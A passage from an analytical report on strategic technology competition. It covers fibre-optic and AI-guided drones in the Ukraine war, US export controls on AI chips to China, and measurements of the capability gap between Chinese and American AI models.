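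Fibre is now scarce. Its price rose from about $4 per kilometre in the spring of 2026 to nearly $30, partly because data centres also need it, according to UNN's *Russia is actively purchasing Chinese fiber-optic cable* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The fibre for a 30-kilometre flight can cost almost $1,000. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026) reports that some Ukrainian manufacturers are turning to Starlink satellite terminals, which cost about $300. Russia buys fibre in bulk directly from Chinese suppliers, while hundreds of Ukrainian companies and middlemen buy it separately.

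### AI guidance for the last stretch

A drone that can finish its attack alone does not need a radio link in the last few seconds. The pilot flies it close to the target and marks the target on the screen. One algorithm then tracks the target in the video while another flies the drone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module costs $50–100 and consists of a camera and a small computer. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the company's own drone, which flies the last 500 metres on its own, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

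CSIS reports that such guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, the average number of drones an army needs per hit would fall from between five and ten to fewer than two. This agrees with the usage reported to CSIS, which was one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But both the success rates and the drone counts come from interviews with people who use or sell the technology. They also count a hit anywhere within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

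National Security Journal reports that the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, found that both sides struggled with AI-guided drones in 2024 and early 2025, and that this pushed them towards fibre-optic ones. The article also quotes a critic who would rather have three standard drones than one with AI on board. Three drones that each have a 15% chance of hitting have a 39% chance of at least one hit, so for a single target the critic is right only if AI guidance performs far worse than CSIS was told.

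In 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government agency that supports defence start-ups, gave seven drone manufacturers the same test. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts, according to RBC-Ukraine. This is better evidence than interviews, but it cannot confirm a hit rate of 70–80%, since a system that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing.

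Ukraine's defense ministry says that AI-guided strikes increased tenfold during 2026 (Defense Daily, *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*). The starting point was probably low. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, out of nearly two million of all kinds. Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). It probably fell well short of that, because the ministry was still choosing which modules to recommend in September 2026.

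Ukrainian companies told CSIS that Russia can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much harder to copy. Russian engineers can still write their own software, and Ukrainian developers build on open-source image-recognition software that anyone can use. By December 2026, some of Russia's long-range Geran drones could steer themselves to a target that a pilot had selected. One recent version also navigates without satellites by comparing the ground with stored images, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026).

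### How soldiers' complaints reach the factory

Ukrainian drone units routinely test and adapt cheap equipment themselves, as Lin recommended. The Azov Brigade prepares fibre-optic drones in a village house and works directly with the manufacturers. In spring 2025, a team commander in another regiment was testing fibre-optic drones from several companies at once. Manufacturers quickly learn from these units what has failed, much as civilian software firms learn from their customers.

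Units can also choose some of their equipment, using points that Ukraine's government awards for strikes they can prove with video. The government counted 819,737 such strikes in 2025 and uses the records to guide military decisions, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's drone army hit 820,000 Russian targets in 2025*. The total may be too high, because units gain from every strike they report.

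Much of Ukraine's drone procurement is still centralised. In 2025 the defence ministry's procurement agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones directly, compared with 200,000 through DOT-Chain Defence, an online system in which units choose their own drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025).

American companies had to travel farther for the same information. Skydio's X2 drone did badly in Ukraine in 2022 because it could not change frequencies. The company's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times over two years while developing a replacement that resists jamming. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that bureaucracy had delayed repairs to other American weapons. A Pentagon official replied that some solutions had arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples.

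Quick feedback is of little use to a jamming unit that cannot get parts. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret told The Kyiv Independent that a change to a Russian drone can, overnight, leave his jamming unit unable to bring it down. The unit needed about 150 devices, but one order that depended on American chips took ten or eleven months and delivered only 12.

Russia has put more of its drone work under central control. Its volunteer groups had developed good drones and tactics, but these spread unevenly through the army. Partly in response to Ukraine's drone units, the defence ministry founded Rubicon in August 2024, combining research, purchasing, training and combat units. Russia has copied both Ukraine's drones and its feedback loop with manufacturers. Rubicon receives drones directly from them and reports faults back. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside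 Rubicon* (2026), it grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later. To do so, it lowered its standards and took crews from ordinary units. Ukraine had likewise weakened its front-line brigades by taking crews from them to expand its best drone regiments.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) concludes that Ukraine has usually innovated first and that Russia often copies and scales up more effectively. In the summer of 2025, for example, one Russian army assigned 560 attack drones a day to a single group hunting supply vehicles along 32 kilometres of front. A Russian volunteer project, however, introduced fibre-optic drones, and Ukrainian start-ups followed. In the Financial Times' *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (2025), Bob Tollast of RUSI argued that Ukraine now needs a clear central plan of its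 own.

### What a short lead is worth

Ukraine caught up with Russia in fibre-optic drones in about ten months, while China needed about twenty years to field a stealth fighter. An FPV drone has few parts, most of them on open sale, and building one takes little of the testing and tacit knowledge that slow the copying of complex weapons. Hezbollah has also adopted fibre-optic drones, according to RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026), and Sutea mentions reports of them in Sudan, among Mexican cartels and in the Chinese army.

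Combat probably speeds this up. The two armies capture each other's equipment, see each new tactic soon after it appears and lose soldiers when they respond slowly. Rivals in peacetime have less to study and less reason to hurry, so ten months may be near the minimum even for a simple technology. Even in war, some weapons were slow to change, such as the ground-launched GBU-39, which took a long time to repair.

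Russia's ten-month lead in fibre-optic drones was long enough to help it retake Kursk, where it could concentrate the drones on one vulnerable road. It had less success in the Donetsk region later in 2025. Russia sent several Rubicon detachments there and took most of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad, but it could not exploit a deep advance near Dobropillia that August. By then Ukraine had fibre-optic drones too and had moved many of its best drone units to the same front.

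## American controls on chip exports to China since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of its best AI chips and the machines for making them. It aimed to slow a rival by denying it something it needed and could not produce. General Groves had tried this with uranium in the 1940s, but the Soviet Union found its own ore. AI chips, however, must be manufactured, and very few countries can make them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the United States and a few democratic allies are the only producers of advanced chips and of many of their inputs.

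AI developers need these chips for compute, the computing power that trains and runs their models. A company with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, says they are meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips or to make the ones "critical for military advantage".

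### Why the best chips are hard to make

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them. A factory builds the circuits on a disc of silicon, layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the material below. The factory then packages the finished processor with stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory.

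Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns, fitting more circuitry onto each chip. Older lithography machines use ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres, and the newest use extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres, which is very difficult to produce and control. The machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and the vaporised tin gives off the light. Air and glass both absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors that are almost atomically smooth.

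Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Like stealth fighters, they are hard to copy because they are complex and building them takes tacit knowledge. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that covers AI risk, the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* concludes that this should keep China from making the two newest generations of chips. Chinese factories can still make decent chips on older machines by printing a layer in several passes, but this is slower and ruins more chips.

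The United States has helped equip chip factories in China. Its exports of chipmaking machinery to the country rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021 and were still $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

### From a ban to licensed sales

The October 2022 rules covered chips above a set level of performance, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and the H800 (which DeepSeek used), that fell just below the limit because the links between chips were slower. In October 2023 BIS changed how it measured performance so that the rules covered these chips too, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20. The United States also persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to bring their controls on chipmaking machinery closer to its own, and in December 2024 it restricted exports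 of high-bandwidth memory.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many chips most countries could buy and restricted China's access to data centres abroad. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before it took effect.

Trump's policy on direct sales changed several times. In the spring of 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it would need a licence even for the H20. In August it approved H20 sales on the condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds. In December Trump announced that China could buy the H200, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates is about six times as powerful as the H20. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, the H200 exceeds the limit in the earlier rules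 almost tenfold. Trump argued that the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

Under the new policy, which took effect on 15 January 2026, BIS would consider each application separately instead of refusing nearly all of them. China could receive no more than half as many chips as Nvidia sold to American customers. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government collected a 25% tariff on them there. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) questions whether the tariff is legal, because Congress has forbidden the government to charge for export licences.

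Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Few of them reached the mainland, because the Chinese government held them back. As of mid-May, Nvidia had delivered no H200s, and a source told Reuters that buyers had withdrawn after guidance from Beijing (Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026)). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent had begun by August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

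For most of 2026, Beijing did more than Washington to keep the H200 out of China. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without explaining why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

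### Smuggling and renting

Chinese companies also obtained chips without Washington's approval. In one case, smugglers moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of top AI chips, replacing the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand. American prosecutors are investigating a much larger buyer, the Singapore company Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Enforcement can reduce this trade. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

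Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in other countries, which was easier than getting them into China. American rules restricted where chips could go but not who could use them over the internet. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

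ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. Their share of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models was higher, about a third, because that training takes large clusters and many of China's own chips are in small ones. That third was equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, roughly the compute that the American developer Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The estimate is rough. In April, before it built a new estimation model, ChinaTalk had put the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third.

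On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give a Chinese-owned company access to more compute than about 750 H100s provide. The rule also covers chips already in place if the data centre later starts serving such a customer (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). A data centre's refusal to identify its customers counts as a warning sign. Some operators with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with exceptions for American companies.

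ChinaTalk measures the effect as the number of months by which the rule delays China in reaching a given level of compute. For every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, the model predicts a delay of slightly more than one month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would therefore require the rule to stop roughly half of China's renting. The delay in the quality of Chinese models would probably be shorter than the delay in compute.

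The rule could fall short in several ways. As written, it does not cover data centres in the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. It exempts compute used only to recommend content to users, which could cover much of what ByteDance rents if officials interpret the exemption broadly. Intermediaries like Megaspeed can hide the real customer. The government's commitment is also in doubt. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

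### Doing more with less

Scarce chips give Chinese developers a strong reason to use each one efficiently. DeepSeek said it had trained the model that made it famous for $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. In November 2026 Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Zhipu says a new design lets the model perform as well as models three or four times its size.

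Efficiency gains make up for only part of a chip shortage, because the techniques behind them spread too. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so American companies can study these techniques and apply them to far more hardware. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps a follower more than the leader, which has no stronger model to learn from.

Chinese policy also puts less weight on the most powerful models than American policy does. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes a Chinese government and industry more interested in efficient models and in getting the rest of the economy to use them. This is close to how Ding thinks countries gain power, and it takes less compute than racing to build the best model, although widespread use still requires chips.

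### Huawei's Ascend chips

China's most direct response to the controls is to make AI chips domestically. Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, sells a series called Ascend. The comparison below, from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, is between Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's Rubin R200.

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 |
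|---|---|---|
| Speed in low-precision arithmetic (quadrillion operations per second) | 2 | 35–50 |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of reading from memory | 4 TB per second | 19.2–22 TB per second |
| Speed of links to other chips | 2 TB per second | 2.6 TB per second |

Huawei comes closest to matching Nvidia in the links between chips, which suits its strategy of joining thousands of weaker processors into one large system. It has installed more than 1,000 of one such system. But matching the raw speed of one Nvidia R200 would take about 18 to 25 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, so Huawei needs to make many more chips than Nvidia, and it makes far fewer. China's abundant electricity helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that it can't make up for a shortage of chips and memory.

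Memory may be the tightest limit on Huawei's output. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Some of Huawei's earlier progress also depended on foreign production, since it had used other firms as a front to get Ascend chips made by TSMC, according to the Congressional Research Service. David Feith of the Hudson Institute wrote in 2026 that a newer chip, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

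Software and reliability are further obstacles. In August 2025 DeepSeek postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, which officials had encouraged it to use (Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025)). Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they could not complete a training run. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*.

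DeepSeek has since continued to move its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's, and Zhipu is working with Huawei too. Huawei has brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027.

### China's own export controls

China can also withhold goods the United States needs. It has restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals chipmakers use, and of magnets made from rare earths, a group of metals found in many motors and weapons. These restrictions have won at least one concession from the United States. In the spring of 2025 BIS required licences for selling chip-design software to China, and it removed the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American firms.

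China still had no equal to the American software, but it could do the United States enough harm to deter it from withholding that software. The threat of another cut-off may also make Washington slower to tighten its rules, although it did not stop the rule on renting in November 2026.

China has begun to consider controls on AI itself. In July 2026 its commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report described in China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*. The ministry had some reason to think that limits would affect foreign users. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to the model a developer chooses, Chinese models' share of American companies' use had risen from 11.5% to 45% in about six months.

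A draft list that followed on 16 October would control 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft does not cover access through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that is already public, so most foreign users would notice little. The controls would also give China much less leverage than rare earths do, since an American company that loses a Chinese model can switch to an American one.

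### How large the gap in compute is

Published estimates of the American advantage range from about tenfold to more than a hundredfold, mostly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of leading developers | about 10 to 1 | Institute for Progress, December 2026 |
| All AI compute available to each country | about 16 to 1 | Institute for Progress |
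| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | more than 25 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute that each country produces | about 50 to 1 | 80,000 Hours |
| American output against Huawei's, 2026 | 43 to 1 up to 111 to 1 | calculated from Institute for Progress figures in Feith |

The ratios for production are the largest because they leave out the American chips that China buys, rents or smuggles. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, summarises an Institute for Progress forecast that China's compute will grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of the 2027 total coming from American-designed chips. In the forecast, which predates the rule on renting, rented compute grows from 1 million H100s to 2.8 million. If the rule works, the 16-to-1 ratio should rise towards the ratios for production.

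Huawei's output is uncertain. The Institute for Progress estimates its 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch AI, a research group, gives Huawei a larger share, partly because it counts only Nvidia's chips on the American side.

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Institute for Progress, 2026) gives the lowest ratio, which compares leading developers with each other. This ratio is probably the most relevant to who has the best model, since one company trains each model. It is smaller than the national ratio, which suggests that leading Chinese developers have a larger share of their country's compute than American ones do of theirs.

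These ratios do not convert directly into a time lag. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that compute alone would put Chinese models about 13 months behind American ones, roughly twice the gap measured in tests. They attribute much of the difference to distillation.

### Whether the controls protect the lead

Supporters of the controls point to this gap and to complaints from Chinese companies. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have spoken publicly about limited access to compute. Chris McGuire (2025), who worked on export policy at the White House, told Congress that controls on chips and chipmaking machinery were among the most powerful tools the United States had against China. Supporters add that American customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, so keeping chips out of China costs the American economy little.

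On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported that Zhipu had missed the planned November release of its new flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that the rule on renting could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot, which trains its Kimi models on rented chips and prefers foreign providers, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That could delay its next flagship to about mid-2027 (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

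These reports rely on anonymous sources. The rule was only a week old, so it can hardly have caused Zhipu to miss its date, which one source blamed partly on American companies' defences against distillation. Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of access, and the company has been trying to rent chips in Europe. The damage will vary between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do.

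China has less compute partly because of the controls and partly because its companies spend less on AI. Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese companies would probably be behind even without the controls, though the shortage of chips may be part of the reason they spend less.

Critics reply that the controls strengthen the Chinese chipmakers they are meant to hold back. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, so Huawei had little chance of selling to the best Chinese developers. After the bans, those developers had to consider Chinese chips, and their purchases and feedback can help Huawei improve. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms worked harder on AI chips after 2022, and that concern about their progress helped persuade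 officials in Washington to allow H200 sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the same argument, which serves Nvidia's commercial interests.

China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. In 2014 it set a goal of leading the world in every part of chipmaking by 2030. When the United States offered the H200, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers. This is strong evidence against Trump's claim that selling American chips would weaken demand for Chinese ones. The controls may still have made a difference, because three years of sudden bans had given Beijing good reason not to rely on American suppliers again.

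Both sides could be right about different periods. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA he expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term, but that the move to Chinese hardware could leave China less exposed to later restrictions. A government would accept that trade-off if it expected the next two or three years to decide the contest, but it has more reason to worry about losing its leverage if it expects decades of competition, as Ding's theory would suggest.

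Chan thinks the real measure will be how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Even if they can, Huawei would still have to produce enough of them without ASML's best machines.

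## Chinese AI models from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1

American export controls have left Chinese developers with far less compute than their American rivals, yet the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones. Researchers measure this capability gap as the number of months one group takes to match the capabilities of another group's best model. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter them, while the leading American models are closed. Comparing open and closed models therefore gives a rough idea of the gap between the two countries.

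### From o1 to R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning and published no training recipe, but it had announced two facts that were useful to rivals. It had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers, and o1 did better the longer it worked on a problem. R1 used the same general approach and performed at about the same level.

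Facts like these matter most when a rival's early attempt fails. Without them, the rival can't tell whether the idea is bad or was poorly executed, and it may give up on a method that works.

DeepSeek gave away more than OpenAI had. It published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs. Qian mentions Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, as prominent researchers who returned to China from the United States. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as the leading American ones, and they have fewer chips for testing new ideas.

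American data companies sell training material to Chinese developers, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in a newsletter on AI research. This material may include the same practice tasks that American companies use for reinforcement learning. The article argues that such purchases, skilled staff and fast releases explain more of China's progress than distillation does.

### How to measure a gap in months

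Epoch AI compares models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests, or benchmarks, even when different models have taken different ones. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The index predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

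score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a steeper slope means small differences in capability produce large differences in score. Epoch picks the values that best fit all the results it has. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. American models had first passed that score 153 days earlier, on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Until then, they had reached only about 150. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind American models, and it scored 6.1 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, the highest-scoring American model at the time.

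Epoch repeats this calculation for every day and takes the average. The gap grows by a day each day until the follower releases something better, so this average is larger than the gap measured only on release days. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

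Open-weight models appear to be closer to the frontier than Chinese models are. Epoch found that they were three months behind closed models on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months behind between January and late May 2026. One reason is that Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models until 2024, when Chinese models were furthest behind.

Epoch's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up was also lenient in 2026. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random selections of the test results, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the rule had required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average gap would have been six months. The gap in points, which averaged eight, supports the larger figure. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI's models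 were gaining about 14 points a year, so eight points represent almost seven months of progress for OpenAI.

All these figures measure how much earlier American models passed the level of the best Chinese model. Estimating how long China will take to match today's best American model requires a forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 extended recent trends to estimate when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The central estimates ranged from about nine to eleven months after the announcement.

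### Private tests and unreleased models

The measured gap between open-weight and closed models can double depending on the benchmark. In the spring of 2026, the best open-weight models were four to six months behind closed ones on nine benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on eight whose questions were at least partly private. Developers can deliberately train on tasks similar to those in a public benchmark, and the questions themselves may get into the training data by accident. Either can raise the score without making the model much better at other work.

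Epoch thinks the developers of open-weight models probably tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks. Interconnects suggests Zhipu has a motive to do this, since its scores affect its share price and its ability to raise money. But American companies also tune for benchmarks, and many buy training data for the ones they are behind on.

The gaps measured on private benchmarks may be somewhat too large. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the models' scores. OpenAI has also had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. Still, other evidence points to a gap of more than six months. In April 2026 the US standards agency NIST judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, according to the Russian edition of *Inc.* Barry's *Open-weight AI models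 are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap in hacking close to Epoch's stricter average.

These comparisons exclude models that outsiders cannot test, which probably hides part of the American lead. Interconnects estimates that Zhipu releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic usually take months. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, but the company released no comparable model for general use until Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. A Chinese model that matched Fable 5 that day would have appeared to catch up completely, although Anthropic had reached that level at least three and a half months earlier.

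A long wait before release also helps the follower directly, because it can keep improving its own model while the American company tests a finished one. Unreleased models matter less to customers, who can't buy them, than to a government that wants to know which country could build the more capable system.

### The narrowing of mid-2026

Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap between American and Chinese models as the percentage difference between each country's best score on LiveBench, a benchmark of puzzles and practical tasks. The gap was 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May. It fell to 6% in June, the month Zhipu released GLM-5.2, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In September it was 3%, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

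These percentages make the race look closer than it was. Scores bunch together as models approach the maximum, so a difference of 3% can represent months of progress. In September, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index with a maximum of 100. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, about the level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 had already scored 60 by then.

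Moonshot's Kimi K3 came much closer. Moonshot announced it on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Cross (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* that it scored 57 on the index, three points below Fable 5. Only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above it.

scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The ECI figure is based on scaling01's own estimate of the model's score, made before Epoch had published one.

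Much of the difference comes from what the two indexes cover. Coding and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, made up 58% of the Intelligence Index at the time, and Kimi K3 was very good at them. It was weaker at mathematics, and on FrontierMath it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, none of which seriously tested mathematics, and even so Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of them.

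In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which surpassed Kimi K3 on many benchmarks with about a quarter as many parameters. According to Interconnects, Zhipu started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and used far more reinforcement learning. But American companies were releasing new models too, and by mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Intelligence Index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

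### New tests and a wider gap

Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (Schock, 2026). Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, on which the gap between the two models was 12 points. Tom's Hardware reports that by late November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

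| 2026 | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5: 60 | GLM-5.2: 51 | 9 |
| July | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| 24 October, old tests | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 |
| 27 October, new tests | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| Late November, new tests | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

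The difference grew by 15 points in about a month. Nine of those points came from the new tests, since the models were the same before and after the tests changed. The other six came mainly from Fable 5.2, which scored seven points more than Opus 5.5, while Kimi's score rose by one.

Scores from different versions of the index are generally not comparable. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 in July but 44 in October because Artificial Analysis switched to harder and more private tests in September.

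In the October version, 60% of the index depends on private questions or answers. Coding results suggest that whether a benchmark is private affects how models rank. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public benchmark. But on FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes, no open-weight model scored above 28%, while Opus 5.5 scored 46%.

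Secrecy cannot fully explain the gap, because two of the largest differences were in science and difficult academic questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for the best American model. On a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions had long been public, it scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. Science now counts for a quarter of the index, so a model that is strong mainly in coding is at a disadvantage.

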